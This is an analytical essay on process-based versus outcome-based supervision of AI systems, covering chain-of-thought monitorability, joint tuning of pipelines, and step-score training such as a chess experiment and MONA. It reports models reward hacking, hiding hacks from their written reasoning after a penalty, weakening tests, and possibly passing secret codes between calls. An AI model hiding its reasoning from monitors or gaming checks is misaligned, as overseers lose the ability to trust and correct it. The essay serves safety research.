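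Current language models have such a limit because they compute each token in a fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses this limit to make the same argument as Emmons and colleagues. But the multiplication tests showed that the limit loosens as models improve, so a step that was too small to hide much reasoning in 2022 may hide a good deal now.

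The talk also notes that models tend to write down their plans, and often fail to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to. This habit is less dependable than the limit on computation. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because CoTControl, the test that measures this ability, didn't exist yet.

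Developers could try to make models write out more of their reasoning. Lanham suggested using models with fewer layers, which can do less reasoning before they have to write. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* shares this goal and warns of a move in the opposite direction, towards models that do much of their reasoning in internal activations, known informally as "neuralese". In a pipeline of such models, each call could contain a long line of reasoning that does not appear in the record. Shallower models would make the record more complete, but each call could do less.

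A large project can also do harm as a side effect, even when nothing is hidden and no step in planning it involved any thought of harm. Critics raised this objection to Lanham's proposal, and Lanham replied that the proposal targets bad reasoning and was never meant to cover every danger. The same limit applies to Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument, because a supervisor who judges a step before seeing its results must be able to predict them. This is easy for a decision to exclude a badly designed trial, but much harder for a plan to reorganise a power grid.

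### When developers tune the parts together

A system can have separate parts with sensible names and still be outcome-based. Stuhlmüller and Byun's example is MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays chess and Go. One of its networks represents the position, another predicts what happens after a move, and a third estimates the value of a position and suggests moves. DeepMind trained the three networks together to win games, so the part that looks like a model of the game doesn't have to describe the game in a way a person would recognise.

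The difference is easy to write down. Suppose step $k$ of a pipeline has adjustable settings $\theta_k$, such as a prompt or a network's weights, and produces an output $y_k$. A developer who supervises the steps separately chooses each $\theta_k$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_k(y_k)\,]$$

where $r_k$ measures how well that step does its own job. A developer who tunes the pipeline as a whole chooses all the settings at once to maximise

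$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,R(A)\,]$$

where $R$ is the score of the final answer $A$. The intermediate outputs don't appear in the second expression. If an output has some meaning for a later step that a reader wouldn't guess, the score is just as high.

Developers can now easily tune whole pipelines with tools such as DSPy, an open-source framework that began at Stanford. DSPy can run a pipeline on a set of training questions and score its final answers. When an answer is right, one standard method saves each call's input and output and reuses some of these records as worked examples in the prompts. Other methods also try different instructions for each call and keep the combination with the best final score.

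Such a tool could make one-sided selection more common in Selection-Inference. If a selection prompt encourages the model to guess the answer first, and the guesses are usually right, the prompt scores well and the tool keeps it. Joint tuning would also favor a secret code between the two calls if one worked. The wiring would stay the same, so someone who checked only the program's structure wouldn't notice.

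Prompt tuning leaves more to inspect than training a network, because a developer can read the new instructions and examples. The developer can have the tool score individual steps as well as the answer. People can also optimise for outcomes by hand, as Ought's staff partly did in iterated decomposition. Reading the failed traces first is an important safeguard, but a developer who keeps any change that raises the score is doing the same thing as DSPy, only more slowly.

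### When the reasoning itself is scored

Scoring the written steps can also go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes. The run was small, and the model never became part of a product.

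| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks fell by only about a tenth. Much of the 61% drop would then come from the model using fewer incriminating words about each hack. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

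This kind of mistake can be hard for developers to avoid. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time.

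Keeping the scorer away from the reasoning may not be enough either. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes a task that a model could not solve honestly, because the researchers had changed the target answer at random. To pass, the model had to read the answer from the checking program or alter that program. The researchers then penalised it for mentioning this in its final output, without scoring its reasoning. Such a penalty can also make the model stop mentioning the trick in its reasoning, because one network writes both texts and training that changes one can change the other.

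A pipeline that uses separately trained models for separate steps, as Creswell and Shanahan's does, should be less prone to such spillover. A pipeline built only from prompts involves no new training, but if the model's earlier training taught it to leave things out of its reasoning, it will also do so in the pipeline.

It is also uncertain how strongly outcome training makes a model pursue its score. Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test that takes versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and trains them on invented documents. The documents describe what the model's grader prefers and what another authority, such as users or the law, prefers. The researchers then track whose preferences each version follows. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect that Apollo Research and OpenAI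 had reported. Outcome training may therefore create this danger in some models and not in others, so it is a risk to test for.

### Can such systems keep up?

Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge that developers can almost always improve a system on any single measure by tuning all its parts together, and that doing so soon makes the parts impossible to interpret on their own. They write that networks trained as a whole displaced structured systems for vision and language in this way. In 2022 they thought either approach could still prevail, partly because most software in use contained little machine learning. Since then, developers have widely adopted agents that choose their own next steps.

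They hoped that process-based systems might preserve their own structure. One part would evaluate proposed changes and reject any that blurred another part's role, even if the change improved results. It isn't clear why the people running the system would keep an evaluator that makes it perform worse. Cost could be a stronger reason to keep the parts separate, because a company can reuse a general-purpose part in many products without training a new system for each.

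Byrnes expects the loss of performance, often called an *alignment tax*, to be very large for advanced systems. He imagines an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that the boss will then judge whether sending it looked like a good idea. The employee has no interest in what the email achieves. According to Byrnes, training on a supervisor's approval of each step would produce a system with this strange outlook, and the outlook would have three costs:

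- *Context.* While designing an aeroplane, the system might propose to ask a bolt supplier about the temperature used to treat its steel. The supervisor would have to recognise this as the one useful proposal among thousands of similar ones, which could require redoing much of the project.
- *Missing information.* The system might propose to spend \$225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule. The supervisor can't tell whether it is really unsure or only giving a reason that sounds good.
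- *Unexplained insight.* In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake. A supervisor who approves only moves that make sense in advance would have rejected it.

A fixed pipeline partly avoids the problem of context, because no call spends months building up knowledge that a supervisor can't read. But it also loses whatever an agent would have gained from that experience. Byrnes sees this as a general dilemma. He stops worrying about secret plans if each step involves only a little hidden computation, but he doubts that such a system can accomplish much. A system with a lot of hidden computation in each step may be useful, but a supervisor can no longer tell from the steps what it is doing.

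His estimate assumes that advanced AI will consist of reinforcement learning systems that plan using a model of the world, roughly as he thinks the brain learns, and he warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models. He also says the tax could be zero or even negative for present systems. Results with pipelines are mixed. Factored decomposition made reasoning more faithful by some measures but less accurate. MAKER used tiny steps and a procedure supplied by people to complete a task that could not be completed in a single long output.

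The argument seems strongest for tasks where nobody can collect outcomes, such as advice on policies that take decades to work. A system trained on results has no obvious advantage there. But developers can still train a system on the ratings people give its finished reports right after reading them. This would count as outcome training, and it would reward reports that persuade readers. The lack of real outcomes is therefore a reason to supervise steps, but it doesn't force developers to do so.

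### Training a model on step scores

The term *process supervision* now often refers to a training method and not to a pipeline. In this method, one model writes its whole chain of thought with the question in view, and the developer rewards it for good steps. It shares some advantages of a fixed pipeline, but not all of them:

| Part of the argument | Fixed pipeline | Training on step scores |
|---|---|---|
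| Understandable steps | The program separates them | The model has to learn to write them |
| Judging steps without the outcome | Possible during a run | Possible during training, if someone can score the steps |
| Parts not tuned together | True if the developer keeps them separate | Not true, because one network writes everything |
| Competitive performance | Often loses accuracy against strong single models | Little or no loss in published tests |

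Training on step scores also leaves open the direct path from question to answer.

Supervising steps is as old as the pipelines. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, including Creswell and Higgins of the Selection-Inference project, compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers for school mathematics problems. Both produced similarly accurate answers, but feedback on final answers left more mistakes in the reasoning behind correct ones. Stuhlmüller and Byun credit Uesato and Christiano with many of the ideas in their essay.

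OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that step feedback could improve accuracy too. OpenAI trained one scoring model on judgements of individual steps and another on final results, then had each pick the best of many solutions to harder mathematics problems. The model trained on steps picked correct solutions more often, and its lead grew when there were more solutions to choose from. OpenAI called this a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better. The test only measured how well the models chose among finished solutions, and OpenAI noted that it was unknown whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

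Current experiments show more directly what outcome training can do to written reasoning. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to find the best move in chess positions. The models first learned from examples to write their analysis in a fixed format: some candidate moves, whether each one captures a piece, how play might continue, and the chance of winning. A program can extract these claims and compare them with the rules and with Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any person. The reward in the next stage of training was

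$$R = R_{\text{form}} + R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda \sum_{k} w_k\, r_k$$

Here $R_{\text{form}}$ rewards the right format and $R_{\text{acc}}$ rewards a good move. Each $r_k$, between 0 and 1, measures the accuracy of one kind of claim. The weights $w_k$ shift during training towards the kinds the model still gets wrong, and $\lambda$ sets how much the reasoning counts overall. For comparison, Kim and colleagues trained the models without step scores.

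| Model | Training | Best move found | Average error in winning chances | Move agrees with the model's own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Examples only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Then outcomes | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Then outcomes and steps | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Examples only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Then outcomes | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
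| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Then outcomes and steps | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

Outcome training made both models much better at chess but made their written analysis much worse. Afterward, the Llama model chose a move that contradicted its own analysis in nearly 70% of positions. The Qwen model began to repeat the same candidate move instead of comparing different ones, and the average number of distinct moves it considered fell from 2.20 to 1.65. Adding step scores repaired the analysis without reducing accuracy.

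The result was similar in school mathematics. With a model of 0.6 billion parameters, adding step scores left accuracy at about 76% but raised the share of correct arithmetic steps from 65.8% to 90.5%. The share of final answers that matched the written reasoning rose from 62.1% to 88.9%.

These gains are partly to be expected, because Kim and colleagues trained the models on much of what they then measured. In a more independent check, three other language models rated the chess analyses without using the engine-based scores. At equal accuracy, analyses from the Qwen model trained with step scores averaged 3.42 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for a version trained only on outcomes. The outcome-only version had never learned the fixed format, which probably explains some of the gap.

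The analysis also may not have produced the move, even when the two agree. A model could pick a move first and then assign it the highest chance of winning. The step scores would discourage this only when the move is bad, because the claimed chance would then be wrong.

Google's accident and this experiment both involved scoring written reasoning, with opposite results. At Google, the penalty fell when the model stopped mentioning its shortcuts, so the scoring rewarded omission. In the chess experiment, the format required certain claims and the program compared them with the truth, so leaving them out didn't help. This suggests that step scores are safer when they reward accurate statements than when they punish revealing ones. But few subjects have anything like Stockfish to check statements against, which limits where developers can use such scores safely.

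### Credit for later steps

It also matters how far the reward for one step depends on later ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step earns credit for its own score and for all the scores that follow:

$$\text{credit for step } k = r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_n$$

Step scores alone don't prevent an agent from cheating at one step to earn reward at a later one. Suppose a programming agent weakens a test at step 3 and passes it easily at step 10. The reward at step 10 then reinforces the change at step 3, even if a supervisor gave step 3 a low score.

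A method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", keeps only $r_k$. The supervisor judges how good the step looks for the project's future, but what happens afterwards doesn't affect the step's reward. In the example, weakening the test would be rewarded only if the supervisor approved of it at the time. Byrnes regards MONA as a newer name for the idea he had discussed, and agrees that it would stop training from rewarding unnoticed, gradually bolder attempts to gain power. He still thinks that it would train a system to propose steps that look better than they are, and that the system could develop long-term goals of its own.

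Creswell and Shanahan's pipeline has a similar property for a simpler reason. Its selection and inference models learned from single steps, so training could not reinforce either model for setting up a later step. A developer who later tuned the pipeline on final answers would remove that protection.

Outcome training can also teach a model to check steps without anyone scoring them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this mathematically, under certain conditions, for models that judge whether a piece of reasoning reaches a correct result. If such a model is usually right but can't tell the answer without thinking, and if the result depends closely on whether each step is correct, then the model's written thoughts must contain information about the steps. The guarantee weakens when the steps determine the result only loosely. A poorly reasoned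 policy can still turn out well, while a proof with one false step usually fails, so training on outcomes would teach a model much less about which steps are sound in a policy argument than in a proof.
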